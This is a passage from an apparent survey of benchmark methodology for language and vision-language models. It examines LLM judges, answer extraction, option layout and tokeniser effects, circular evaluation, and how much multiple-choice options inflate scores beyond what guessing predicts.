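A very small model that had the reference answer graded far better than a model several hundred times its size that did not have it. For ordinary multiple choice, 85% of the disagreements were items that the tested model got right when given options but wrong in its own words. The true-or-false method gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but its agreement score (π) was only 0.43. The two methods often gave credit for different items, which the averages hid.

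No such software exists for most questions in MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, or GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Chandak and colleagues therefore graded 800 responses from four leading models by hand, spending more than a minute on each and using web search and calculators. They kept only the questions that both graders thought had a single correct answer and were specific enough to answer without options, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

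The methods ranked in much the same order. Recent models that compared answers with a reference agreed with a human grader about as well as the other human grader did, and even Qwen3-4B came close. Models that judged without a reference agreed less, and multiple choice less still. When DeepSeek v3 and OpenAI's o4-mini judged without a reference, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers marked as correct.

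This is strong evidence that models can match answers as well as people can, but weaker evidence that the resulting scores are correct. The human graders, like the matching model, compared each response with the reference, so if the reference is wrong, both will probably make the same mistake. The comparison with multiple choice is indirect, since the people graded a written response and the multiple-choice score came from a separate response to a different prompt. The filter also removed more than half of the questions and left a larger share from science and mathematics, so the result applies to questions with one specific answer.

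The result is also recent. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) found that more than half of string matching's failures on factual text questions involved answers equivalent to the reference answer. They also found that the automatic judges of the time could not reliably grade long answers from language models, and concluded that there was no substitute for human graders. Chandak and colleagues agree that older models were not good enough at matching responses to reference answers.

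### Judge errors on visual questions

*VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced 300 questions about tiny details in crowded scenes. Answers were graded by exact match and, where necessary, by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was given the image and the reference answer. Three human reviewers then checked 1,800 answers, both accepted and rejected, from six runs of five models. They agreed with the automatic grade on 96.44% of them. Of the 64 grading errors, 61 were wrong answers that had been accepted and three were right answers that had been rejected. One of the wrongly accepted answers was "A Hello Kitty doll", where the reference was "Cat".

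These errors raised the average score from 44.06% to 47.28%. This 3.2-point overcount is larger than the average undercount Ye and colleagues found for the open models on four of their six benchmarks. The benchmarks and judges differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but using a judge can clearly replace an undercount with an overcount. The overcount also varied from 0 to 4.67 points between runs, which is enough to reorder models with similar scores.

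Other judges tend to be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of Korean legal questions without images, the judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of the answers and wrongly accepted about 1%. Most of the wrong rejections occurred when the reference answer was short and the model's answer added detail. An evaluator therefore can't assume that judges are lenient and subtract a few points from the score.

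Small checks can make a judge look more reliable than it is. *LogiScope-VQA* (2026), a benchmark about hazards in warehouses and similar sites, tested its judge on 100 questions. The judge repeated its verdict more than 93% of the time and agreed with human experts more than 87% of the time. The paper takes this as proof that the judge is reliable, but disagreement on about one answer in eight could easily outweigh a difference of a few points between two models, unless the errors affect both equally.

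### Versions, bias and cost

A common objection to using models as judges is that scores change when the judge does. Zhang and colleagues used the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o to grade 12 models on MM-Vet, a benchmark with long written answers. The August version gave scores about 6% higher, mainly because it tended to give nearly correct answers 1.0 where the May version gave 0.9. Both versions ranked the models in the same order. They still concluded that evaluators should convert written questions to multiple choice, because companies retire old versions and later scores then can't be compared with earlier ones.

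A less drastic remedy is to let the judge answer only "Correct" or "Incorrect", so that there are no partial scores, such as 0.9, to round up. Chandak and colleagues recommend judges with downloadable weights, which no company can withdraw. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* uses a fixed judge model and settings and reports them with every score.

Newer results suggest that changing the judge still matters, but less. In *MInfoVisQA*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) regraded four models' answers to questions about charts and tables. Compared with the scores given by GPT-6 Astra, those from GPT-5.5 were 0.95 to 1.48 points higher, and those from Qwen3.8-27B were 0.03 to 2.41 points lower. The models' ranking stayed the same. The experiment had no human grades, so it cannot show which judge was most accurate.

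Compressing a judge model can change its verdicts. In *Grounding the Ungroundable* (2026), switching from a compressed to a full-precision version of the same judge changed 56 of 1,157 verdicts on visual questions, or 4.8%. Most of the changes cancelled out, so the overall score moved by 0.26 points. Of five empty answers, the compressed version accepted three and the full-precision version accepted two, an error that a one-line program could prevent.

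A judge may also be biased, especially when it grades answers from its own model family. Chen and colleagues checked for this in two runs where Gemini 3.1 Pro judged its own answers. The human audit lowered those scores by 3.00 and 0.00 points, compared with 3.67 to 4.67 for the other four runs. They found no clear sign that the judge favoured its own answers, though two runs are too few to rule out a small effect.

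A judge may also rely on its own knowledge instead of the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on text questions by replacing correct references with wrong ones and having judges grade against those. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, and it lost at most 2.8 points in any of the main tests. Qwen-3-30B's accuracy fell to 49.3%, but that of a version that reasons before answering fell only to 85.2%.

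When a reference answer is outdated or wrong, a judge that ignores it may be factually correct and still misreport the benchmark's score. This problem is probably smaller for many visual questions, because a judge that isn't given the photograph has no other information about, for example, the colour of someone's coat. It could still arise when the question asks for general knowledge about something in the image.

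*Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) takes a majority vote among GPT-4o, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen-3.6-27B to reduce the bias of any single judge. Voting helps if the judges make different mistakes, but it doesn't correct mistakes they share, such as rejecting a correct answer that the references omit.

Three judges also cost more than one. *Beyond Entity Recognition* saves money by sending the judges only the answers that fail exact match, but the saving depends on how often models' answers match the reference exactly. In the test by Jiang and colleagues, most answers from all four models failed exact match and needed a judge.

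Chandak and colleagues found that judging answers costs little compared with producing them. Across 17 text models, answer matching with DeepSeek v3 cost no more in total than multiple choice, because the models wrote longer responses when they saw options. They often solved the problem first and then, if their answer wasn't listed, tried again or went through the options one by one. The comparison would differ for a model that follows the instruction to answer with a single letter, since its multiple-choice response would cost almost nothing.

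## Option labels, order and layout

Multiple choice avoids these disputes over wording, but the score can still depend on how the evaluator lays out the options and how they find the label in the model's output.

### Assembling the prompt

Besides the question, the options and the instruction, a multiple-choice prompt needs a set of labels, a delimiter that sets each label off from its option, a separator between options, and an order. In a notation adapted from Rosenthal and colleagues, the prompt is

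$$q \;\|\; \ell_1\, d\, o_{\pi(1)} \; s \; \ell_2\, d\, o_{\pi(2)} \; s \;\cdots\; s \; \ell_k\, d\, o_{\pi(k)} \;\|\; \text{instruction},$$

where $d$ is the delimiter, $s$ the separator, $\pi$ the order, and $\|$ joins pieces of text. The labels stay in place when the options move, so a new order can give the right answer a new letter.

Benchmarks have no standard layout for answer options. For the photograph of the jet, the list could read "A. Lufthansa, B. Air France, C. KLM, D. Delta" on one line, or "(a) Lufthansa", "(b) Air France" and so on, each on its own line. *MMBench* uses "A." with semicolons between the options. A-OKVQA, a set of general-knowledge questions about photographs, uses "(a)" with line breaks. V\*Bench, which asks about details in high-resolution photographs, uses "A." with line breaks.

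### Finding the label in a written reply

The strictest way to score a reply is exact match. Rosenthal and colleagues used this rule, which accepts "A" but marks "A." and "A)" as wrong. It is reliable only if the model follows the instruction exactly.

*MMBench* can give credit for answers without a recognizable option label. A program first looks for a label in the reply. If it finds none, GPT-4 receives the question, options and reply and picks the option that fits best. This second step raised the score of VisualGLM-6B, a small open model, from 39.9% to 63.1%, because the program could find a label in only 65% of its replies. GPT-4V, one of the strongest models in the test, gained 3.6 points. GPT-4 makes some mistakes in this step, choosing the same option as human readers for 91.5% of about 420 replies that the program couldn't read.

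Extracting a model's answer is harder when the model reasons before it answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic extraction with human readings of 1,000 replies from eight text models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. When the prompt fixed the answer format, both pattern matching and a language model trained for extraction reached 0.98. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, pattern matching fell to 0.84 and the extraction model to 0.90. But reasoning also raised the models' average accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 58.0% to 60.3%, so a format that makes answers easier to extract can lower a model's accuracy.

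### Reading the answer from probabilities

An evaluator can avoid extracting an answer from the model's reply by comparing the probabilities the model gives to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token. But these probabilities can describe replies the model would rarely produce, for example when its most likely reply begins with "Sure" instead of a label.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared first-token answers with written answers for six text models. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the two methods gave different answers for Llama-2-7B-Chat on 51.4% of the questions. Its accuracy was 41.0% by written answer and 34.9% by first token. For Mixtral, a stronger model, the methods differed on 9.0% of the questions, and accuracy was almost equal, at 66.3% and 65.9%. On opinion questions, which Llama-2-7B-Chat often refused to answer, the disagreement reached 66.2%.

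The first token also depends heavily on the prompt. When Wang and colleagues included a sample answer reading "Answer: C", Llama-2-70B-Chat chose C about 85% of the time as judged by its first token, while its written answers were spread more evenly. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that written answers were also more robust to changes in option order if the first token and the written answer disagreed on more than half the questions. These are old text models, and the two agreed more often in the stronger ones, which suggests that the problem shrinks as models learn to follow instructions.

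The third method is to rank the unseen options by probability. *ReForm-Eval* (2023) compared it with written labels on 16 open multimodal models with about 7 billion parameters, using questions from 61 existing datasets. For the written labels, the prompt included one solved example, "The answer is (A) Yes", to show the format. The ranking used raw probabilities, not corrected for length.

Most models still did better under ranking, some by a wide margin. On questions about recognising and locating objects, BLIVA's score rose from 43.4% with labels to 78.2% with ranking, and one version of LLaVA rose from 34.4% to 70.3%. BLIP-2 fell slightly, from 76.6% to 74.4%. BLIVA's average rank across all the abilities tested rose from eighth to second.

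*ReForm-Eval* attributes the gap to weak instruction-following, but the solved example had already fixed the most obvious failure, which was replying without a label. On one dataset, it raised the share of replies containing a label from 85% to 100% for LLaVA and from 65% to 100% for another model, Shikra. The remaining gap may come from trouble matching letters to options, as with GPT-3 on the science questions. Ranking can also help a model that doesn't use the image, if the right option happens to be the most ordinary text, so a higher score under ranking is not necessarily a better measure of vision.

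### The same questions in 48 layouts

Rosenthal and colleagues tested how much layout alone can change a score. They combined four label sets (A, a, 1 and I), four delimiters ("A.", "A:", "A)" and "(A)") and three separators (comma, semicolon and line break) to make 48 layouts. Seven open models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters answered the questions in five datasets in every layout. To control for order, the researchers presented each question once for every rotation of its options and counted each rotation as a separate question. The models produced 6.8 million answers in total, all without random sampling.

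On A-OKVQA, LLaVA-OneVision (LLaVA-OV) ranked second from last in one layout and first in another. The table shows accuracy in both layouts, the share of replies in the first of these that were valid labels, and the lowest and highest accuracy across all 48 layouts.

| Model | "(a)", line breaks | Valid labels, "(a)" | "A.", commas | Range over 48 layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.0% | 100% | 87.3% | 85.1–88.2% |
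| Phi-4 | 82.6% | 100% | 82.8% | 68.3–83.0% |
| Phi-3.5 | 78.7% | 96.2% | 76.9% | 69.9–81.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.1% | 100% | 78.0% | 77.1–78.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 44.3% | 54.0% | 83.6% | 35.8–86.8% |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 42.4% | 47.5% | 89.9% | 3.8–91.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12.3% | 13.9% | 73.8% | 8.3–79.1% |

The layout with "(a)" and line breaks is standard for A-OKVQA, so an evaluator who followed the convention would have got the low scores.

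Rosenthal and colleagues say that failures to follow the instruction do not explain the instability. LLaVA-OV's 47-point swing is hard to reconcile with that claim. With the "(a)" layout, fewer than half of its replies were valid labels, but 89% of the valid ones were correct, about the same as its accuracy with "A.". The model could generate only as many tokens as the longest label needs, which is one for a letter. If it started its reply with "(a", the reply would have failed exact match even when option a was right.

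Another result from the same study supports this conclusion. The study also scored A-OKVQA by comparing the probabilities each model gave to the four option labels, after dividing out the model's general preference for particular labels. With this method, LLaVA-OV scored 91.4%, Qwen2-VL 87.2% and LLaVA-1.5 77.1%. The models could evidently choose the right option, and most of the points they had lost came from how the evaluator read their replies.

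Layout can also make a model choose the wrong answer. With Roman numerals, dots and line breaks, LLaVA-OV gave a valid label 99.4% of the time, but its accuracy was 59.9%, compared with 91.1% when the labels were capital letters.

Rankings changed less on the other datasets. They were still unstable on MME-RealWorld-Lite, where first place shifted among three models. On MMBench and V\*Bench, Qwen2.5-VL always came first while the models below it changed places. On HRBench-4K, the whole order was fairly steady.

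Larger and newer models still vary, but by much less than LLaVA-OV. On V\*Bench, GPT-5.2-nano scored between 57.2% and 61.4% depending on the layout, and GPT-5.2-mini between 67.6% and 71.8%. Each range is 4.2 points, or about 25 of the 596 prompts. A difference that size could easily change the order of two similar models, but nano never scored above mini. Larger models do not always vary less than smaller ones. Gemma-3-27B varied more than Gemma-3-4B, although the range was only 2.7 points for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, compared with 9.1 for the 7B version. The 7B version still scored higher than the 32B version in seven layouts.

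### What a bracket does to the tokens

Rosenthal and colleagues trace part of the effect to the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. LLaVA-OV and both Qwen models use the same tokeniser. It splits "A." into "A" and ".", and "(1)" into "(", "1" and ")", but it splits "(A)" into only two tokens, "(A" and ")". The list of options therefore has no separate "A" token, although the model has to write "A". The model needs to have learned that "(A" and "A" refer to the same option.

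Layouts that fuse the label in this way lowered accuracy by an average of 43.4 points for LLaVA-1.5, 30.6 for LLaVA-OV, 18.3 for Qwen2-VL and 5.0 for Phi-3.5. Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-VL were no less accurate with fused labels. Gemma-3's tokeniser keeps the label separate in all 48 layouts, and its accuracy varied least.

To explain the difference, Rosenthal and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the vectors for the fused and separate tokens (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones). It was 0.61 for Phi-4 and between 0.01 and 0.27 for the four models that did worse with fused labels. But it was also low, at 0.24, for Qwen2.5-VL, which did not do worse. Qwen2.5-VL has the same tokeniser as Qwen2-VL, so its better handling of fused labels probably comes from training.

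Fusion can't be the whole cause either. The shared tokeniser splits "(A)" and "(a)" into two tokens each, yet with line breaks LLaVA-OV scored 90.7% on A-OKVQA with capital letters and 42.4% with small ones. More likely, fusion creates a risk, and whether the model then writes an unacceptable label depends on its training data. The risk matters because MMMU and *MMMU-Pro* both use the "(A)" style.

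### How decisively a model copies a label

Some label sets work better than others even when every label is a separate token. Rosenthal and colleagues examined the attention heads of Qwen2.5-VL to find out why. An attention head determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one, and some heads mainly copy a token from the prompt into the answer.

For each attention head, they measured the attention to each option's label at the point where the model writes its answer, and subtracted the second-highest value from the highest. A large margin means the head attends to one label much more than to any other. They kept the four heads whose margins ranked in the top ten for each of the four label sets, and added up their margins.

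| Labels | A-OKVQA margin | A-OKVQA accuracy | V\*Bench margin | V\*Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 0.609 | 87.5% | 0.651 | 80.1% |
| A, B, C, D | 0.596 | 87.6% | 0.648 | 79.6% |
| alpha, beta, gamma, delta | – | – | 0.620 | 76.7% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.526 | 85.7% | 0.543 | 75.5% |
| I, II, III, IV | 0.509 | 86.2% | 0.499 | 74.3% |

The correlation between margin and accuracy is high, at 0.930 on A-OKVQA and 0.934 on V\*Bench, but it is based on only four and five data points, respectively, from a single model. On A-OKVQA, the accuracies also differ by only two points. Label sets that are harder for some other reason could produce both a smaller margin and more errors. Margin is therefore a plausible explanation for modest differences in one fairly stable model, but these correlations provide little evidence about the collapse of LLaVA-OV.

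The Greek labels tested whether models do better with the labels most common in their training data. Greek labels such as "alpha" are rare in multiple-choice questions, but they worked better than Roman numerals for both models tested, Qwen2.5-VL and Phi-4. Labels with a meaning of their own did badly. With "key", "desk", "tree" and "sea", Phi-4 averaged 45.0% on V\*Bench, compared with 73.2% for capital letters.

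### Circular evaluation

The order of the options can matter more than the labels. *ReForm-Eval* repeated science questions with different instructions, labels and orders, and measured the variation in each model's answers by their entropy, $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, where $p_j$ is the share of repetitions in which the model chose option $j$. Entropy is zero if the model always chooses the same option. When models wrote their answers, the average entropy was 0.16 when the instructions changed, 0.33 when the labels changed and 0.55 when the order changed.

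*MMBench* introduced circular evaluation to deal with this. The evaluator asks a four-option question four times, each time moving the first option to the end and the others up one place, and gives credit only if the model is right every time. Stopping at the first wrong answer saves some queries. The table compares three guessing strategies, assuming correct answers are spread evenly over the positions.

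| Behaviour | Ordinary score | Circular score |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses independently each time | 25% | 1/256, or 0.4% |
| Always answers "A" | 25% | 0% |
| Always picks the same option by its content | 25% | 25% |

A model that picks the most familiar airline, for example, will choose "Air France" as its label changes from B to A to D to C, and will pass whenever Air France is the right answer. Circular evaluation therefore removes luck that comes from position, but not clues in the wording of the options.

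Requiring a correct answer in every rotation also gets stricter as options are added. A model that guesses independently each time passes a question with $k$ options with probability $k^{-k}$, which is 1/4 for two options and less than one in 800,000 for seven. *MangaUB* (2024), a benchmark about comics with up to seven options per question, therefore adds a second score for questions with more than four. This score accepts an answer if the model chose it more often than any other across the rotations.

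In the original *MMBench* tests, OpenFlamingo v2 fell from 36.7% to 2.6% and GPT-4V from 85.1% to 74.3%. If GPT-4V's errors had been independent, an accuracy of 85.1% on each pass would have given only about 52% on four-option questions. Its errors must have clustered on the same questions, as one would expect of a model that knows some answers and not others. (Some *MMBench* questions have two or three options, which accounts for part of the difference.)

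*Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (2026), which introduced the DatBench benchmark, compared ordinary and circular scores for 27 open models with up to about 10 billion parameters. Models with circular scores near zero often got 20–30% under ordinary scoring. The two scores converged only for strong models, so the same improvement raises the circular score by more points. DatBench uses circular evaluation for questions that need their options, such as "Which of the following...".

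The DatBench paper goes too far in describing the circular score as genuine capability. A model that can identify the airline but drifts towards "A" when its answer is uncertain may fail one rotation in four and get no credit. Such a model's ability lies between its circular score and its higher ordinary score.

It is less clear how often the choice between ordinary and circular scoring changes a ranking. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) found that model rankings stayed broadly the same, and recommends ordinary scoring because it takes less computation. But in the *MMBench* results, CogVLM-Chat led mPLUG-Owl2 by 5.8 points under ordinary scoring and trailed it by 1.1 under circular scoring. Evaluators still use the stricter circular rule, as *Learning from Another Angle* (2026) does for the English and Chinese versions of *MMBench*.

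Rotating the answer options does not remove the effect of layout, since every pass uses the same labels and punctuation. All the swings in scores that Rosenthal and colleagues found remained after they averaged over the rotations.

### The wording of the instruction

The instruction after the options matters too. Ismithdeen and colleagues tried 61 prompts on ten models, using two image benchmarks (MMStar and MMMU-Pro) and one video benchmark. Their baseline prompt was "Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly." They compared its score with a trimmed mean, the average score across prompts after dropping the top and bottom 10%.

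The baseline suited open models but not GPT-4o. InternVL2.5-1B scored 50.0% on MMStar with the baseline, against a trimmed mean of 43.6%, while GPT-4o scored 53.5% on MMMU-Pro, against a trimmed mean of 57.8%. Open models generally did best with short, direct instructions, and step-by-step reasoning didn't help them. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better when the prompt left room for reasoning, and worse when they had to answer with only a letter. Giving every model the same terse prompt can therefore favour the models that gain least from reasoning.

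Ismithdeen and colleagues conclude that proprietary models are more sensitive to wording than open ones, but they tested only two proprietary models, both from 2024. Many of the 61 prompts also ask for different things. One states that option A has a 25% chance of being correct, and another asks the model to act as a careless student, which cut the proprietary models' accuracy by about half. The spread in scores across these prompts therefore reflects how well models follow instructions as well as how unstable they are, and isn't comparable with the spread across the 48 layouts.

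Ismithdeen and colleagues found that labels in the "(A)" style slightly improved the accuracy of open models, including LLaVA-OV and Qwen2-VL, both of which did very badly with "(a)" in the layout study. The capital letters may explain some of the difference, but the scoring also differed. Ismithdeen and colleagues extracted the letter from each reply instead of requiring an exact match, so a reply of "(A" would probably have counted as A. In a manual check on two other models, their program found the intended letter more than 99% of the time.

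## What the options give away

Even when the layout causes no trouble and the evaluator reads every label correctly, a multiple-choice prompt differs from the bare question because it contains the right answer. A model can pick that answer by luck, by ruling out distractors, or by noticing something odd about the list. The chance of a lucky guess is the easiest to calculate, so it makes a natural baseline.

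### What guessing predicts

Suppose a model answers a share $a$ of the items correctly in its own words, and the evaluator then adds $k$ options to each item. If the model still gets the same items right and guesses at random on the rest, its expected multiple-choice score is

$$a+\frac{1-a}{k}.$$

A model that scores 40% on written answers should therefore score 55% with four options, because it would guess a quarter of the remaining 60% correctly. This gain from guessing shrinks as models improve, from 25 points for a model that can't answer anything to 2.5 points for one that scores 90% on written answers. Scores in the two formats would converge for strong models even if the options contained no clues.

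The excess over guessing is the actual multiple-choice score $m$ minus this prediction:

$$E=m-\left(a+\frac{1-a}{k}\right).$$

Two studies use this expression under different names. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, plot the prediction next to the models' scores and call it a random-guessing upper bound. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, define a quantity they call exploitation:

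$$\left(m-\frac{1}{k}\right)-a\cdot\frac{k-1}{k}.$$

Since $a(k-1)/k = a-a/k$, this equals $m-a-(1-a)/k$, which is $E$ again. Both names are slightly misleading, because the prediction is an upper bound only if the model uses the options just to guess, and a positive excess can have harmless causes.

### The excess in published scores

The table shows the excess for MMMU and for AI2D, a set of multiple-choice questions about school science diagrams. The calculation uses four options per question. Some MMMU questions have more or fewer, so the MMMU results are approximate.

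| Models and benchmark | With options | In writing | Guessing predicts | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 open models, AI2D | 77.6% | 40.5% | 55.4% | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMMU, options removed | 51.6% | 21.4% | 41.1% | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMMU, questions rewritten | 51.9% | 31.9% | 48.9% | 3.0 |
| InternVL3-8B, MMMU, questions rewritten | 60.0% | 32.1% | 49.1% | 10.9 |
| GPT-5, MMMU, questions rewritten | 79.2% | 59.5% | 69.6% | 9.6 |

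*Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, the DatBench paper, removed the options from AI2D questions and used Qwen3-30B to grade the written answers by answer matching. The average score fell by 37 points. Guessing accounts for 15 of these, leaving about 22 that it doesn't explain.

Grading errors are unlikely to explain the 22 points. With four options, every point that a judge wrongly takes off the written score adds three quarters of a point to the excess. To produce all 22 points, the judge would have had to reject correct answers to nearly 30% of all the questions, or half of the answers it marked wrong. Vague questions are a more serious possibility. DatBench keeps MMBench and MME-RealWorld in multiple-choice form because many of their questions don't make clear what kind of answer would count. For AI2D, GPT-5.2 checked the 342 questions that all 27 models had missed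 and found 111 ambiguous. But the benchmark has 3,088 questions, and those that only some models missed did not get this check.

The paper is also inconsistent about how the strongest models did. Its abstract reports drops of up to 35%, and its introduction says the model with the best multiple-choice score lost nearly 35 points. But the average loss was 37 points, and the largest loss can't be smaller than the average. Elsewhere, the paper describes the two formats as converging for models that score above 80% with options, which doesn't fit a loss of 35 points. A model that fell from 88% to 53%, for example, would have an excess of 23 points, about the same as the average. The average drop may well be right, but these figures don't support the idea that strong models avoid it.

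Liu and colleagues measured the written score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMMU in two ways. In one test they deleted the options, and in the other they had a language model rewrite the questions to work without them. Deleting the options gave a lower score, partly because it can leave the required form of the answer unclear. One engineering question asks for the efficiency of a refrigeration cycle and the power it needs. The rewritten version specifies kilowatts and asks for two numbers separated by a comma. For a question about the maker of a car, the rewritten version accepts "BMW AG" as well as "BMW".

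The two tests also cover different questions. Only 44.1% of MMMU's validation questions still made sense with the options deleted. Rewriting kept all of them, partly because 18.2% of the rewritten questions still list the options, as statements for the model to label true or false. So deleting the options probably overstates the excess, and rewriting may understate it. The figure of 10.5 points is also rough, because it is unclear whether the 51.6% in the table covers all the questions or only those that made sense without options.

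Subtracting the effect of guessing changes the comparison between models. GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B both lose about 20 points on the rewritten questions, but the part of the drop that guessing doesn't explain is three times as large for GPT-5. Liu and colleagues suggest that many open models overfit to multiple choice, citing R1-OneVision-7B, which fell from 28.9% on multiple choice to 4.7% on written answers on EMMA, a benchmark of scientific reasoning. But a model that can answer 4.7% of the questions in writing should score 28.5% on four-option questions if it guesses the rest, so guessing explains almost all of that drop.

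Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and then retested it on MMMU. The excess in the table again assumes four options.

| Further training | With options | Questions rewritten | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 31.9% | 3.0 |
| On multiple-choice questions | 58.3% | 25.3% | 14.3 |
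| On rewritten versions of such questions | 56.4% | 37.0% | 3.7 |

Training on multiple-choice questions raised the multiple-choice score and lowered the written one. A little under half of the increase in the gap between them comes from the lower written score, which may have fallen only because the model learned to answer with a letter. Still, two training sets with similar content moved the written score in opposite directions, so a rising multiple-choice score is poor evidence that a model has become better at answering questions.

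### Partial knowledge

Some of the excess probably comes from real knowledge that is too incomplete to produce a written answer. For the photograph of the jet, where the options are Lufthansa, Air France, KLM and Delta, a model might be able to rule out Lufthansa and Delta from the colours but not decide between the other two. It would get no credit for writing "a European airline", but given the options, it can guess between Air France and KLM and be right half the time.

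In general, a model that can rule out $j$ distractors and guesses among the remaining options is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{k-j}.$$

With four options, a model's chance of guessing correctly rises from 25% to 33%, 50% and finally 100% as it rules out one, two and three distractors. In the last case, it picks the right answer without any direct evidence for it.

Published scores give an idea of how much models would have to rule out. If a model keeps all its correct written answers when it sees the options, its success rate on the items it missed in writing is

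$$r=\frac{m-a}{1-a}.$$

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the rewritten MMMU questions, $r$ is 29%, only a little better than chance. For GPT-5 it is 49%, and for the 27 models on AI2D it is 62%. GPT-5 would get about 49% if it ruled out two distractors on every question it had missed, but also if it recognised the right answer to about a third of those questions and guessed blindly on the rest. The average can't show which of these happened.

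Models also lose some correct answers when they see options, for instance because a distractor is tempting. In the mathematics test by Chandak and colleagues, about 15% of the disagreements between the formats were of this kind. If a model loses a share $s$ of its correct written answers, and $r$ is still its success rate on the other items, then

$$E=(1-a)\left(r-\frac{1}{k}\right)-a\,s.$$

The excess can therefore be close to zero even if the model uses the options heavily, as long as the distractors mislead it about as often as the list helps it.

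Whether partial knowledge deserves credit depends on the purpose of the test. The model has the same choices as in the multiple-choice item when a program uses it to sort photographs into folders for four airlines, but not when a traveller asks it which airline a photograph shows.

Models can get other questions right without knowing the subject. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gives the example of a question about what could demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that releases heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw only the options, correctly picked the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle.

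### Adding options to written questions

Taking the options away from a multiple-choice question can leave it too vague to answer. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by adding options to questions written for free answers. They used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and VisualSimpleQA, a similar set about images. They gave each question six options, the right answer and five plausible distractors that people prepared with help from GPT-4.1.

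The models tested included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B. On both sets, scores with options were consistently well above what the written scores plus guessing would predict. Vague questions can't explain this excess, because the questions could already be answered without options, so the experiment is stronger evidence than the drop on AI2D. Its weakness is that the size of the excess depends on the distractors. Obviously wrong options would produce a large excess for almost any model.

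Two of the text questions show how a model can answer wrongly in writing but correctly when given options. One asks when William Schwartz discovered that the drug sulfanilamide also acts as a diuretic in people with heart failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 1937. With options, it chose the correct answer, 1949, and explained that someone else had made a related observation in 1937. This looks like a fact the model could recognise but not recall. The other question asks for the date of a resolution in the South Dakota legislature. Qwen2.5-72B described an imaginary search of the records and gave a date in 2021. With options, it described another imaginary search and picked the right date in 2022, which could easily have been a lucky guess.

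### Taking away the right answer

Liu and colleagues replaced the right answer with "none of the above" in MMMU and the text benchmark MMLU-Pro. A model that can rule out every distractor should still do well after this change, but one that only picks the most plausible option will choose a distractor.

When the answer options for a painting included "egg tempera", one model described the painting's matte finish and delicate colours as typical of that technique. When "none of the above" replaced "egg tempera", the model described the same painting as typical of oil paint. Its description seems to have depended on the options available.

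To see how common such cases are, they examined MMMU questions that a model had answered correctly in the original form and wrongly in the new one. A language model judged whether the reasoning supported the chosen option. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the reasoning didn't support the choice in 21.9% of the original answers and 63.8% of the new ones, and three other open models showed similar increases. Often, a model had worked out the right answer, failed to find it in the list, and picked a distractor anyway. These rates cover only questions on which the replacement caused an error, so they don't show how often the replacement causes errors.

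Liu and colleagues also found that when they removed the right answer, models often chose its old letter. They suspect that the models had memorised the test. On MMMU, eight models did this 30.6% to 42.5% of the time. If these are shares of the wrong answers, the evidence is weak, because a model that picks one of three distractors at random will hit the old letter up to a third of the time. The rates on MMLU-Pro were 28.5% to 36.2%, which is more suspicious with ten options. But memorisation isn't the only possible explanation, because the next option moved up and took the removed answer's letter. In a list of numbers in ascending order, that option is often the closest to the right answer.

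"None of the above" was always correct in this experiment, so a model's score would rise or fall with its tendency to choose that option. Raman and colleagues used a better design for text questions. With $k$ options per question, they put "none of the above" in place of the right answer in one question out of $k$ and in place of a distractor in the others, so that always choosing it would score no better than chance.

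Accuracy fell by 2 to 15 points for most of the models tested when the right answer could be missing from the options. One version of DeepSeek R1 chose "none of the above" for 58% of the questions where it was correct and for only 6% of the others, so the model had no general bias toward that option. It still picked a distractor for the other 42% of the questions where "none of the above" was correct, presumably because it either didn't know the answer or gave the listed options more weight than its own reasoning.

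### Reasoning before and after the options appear

Raman and colleagues mainly wanted to find out when the options help. They tested 27 models on 15 text-only benchmarks and varied what they showed each model while it reasoned.

| What the model sees | What the score includes |
|---|---|
| The question only | Solving the problem and writing out the answer |
| The question and options together | Solving, plus any help from the options during the reasoning |
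| The question first, and the options after the reasoning | Solving, plus matching the result to an option |
| The options only | Whatever the list gives away by itself |

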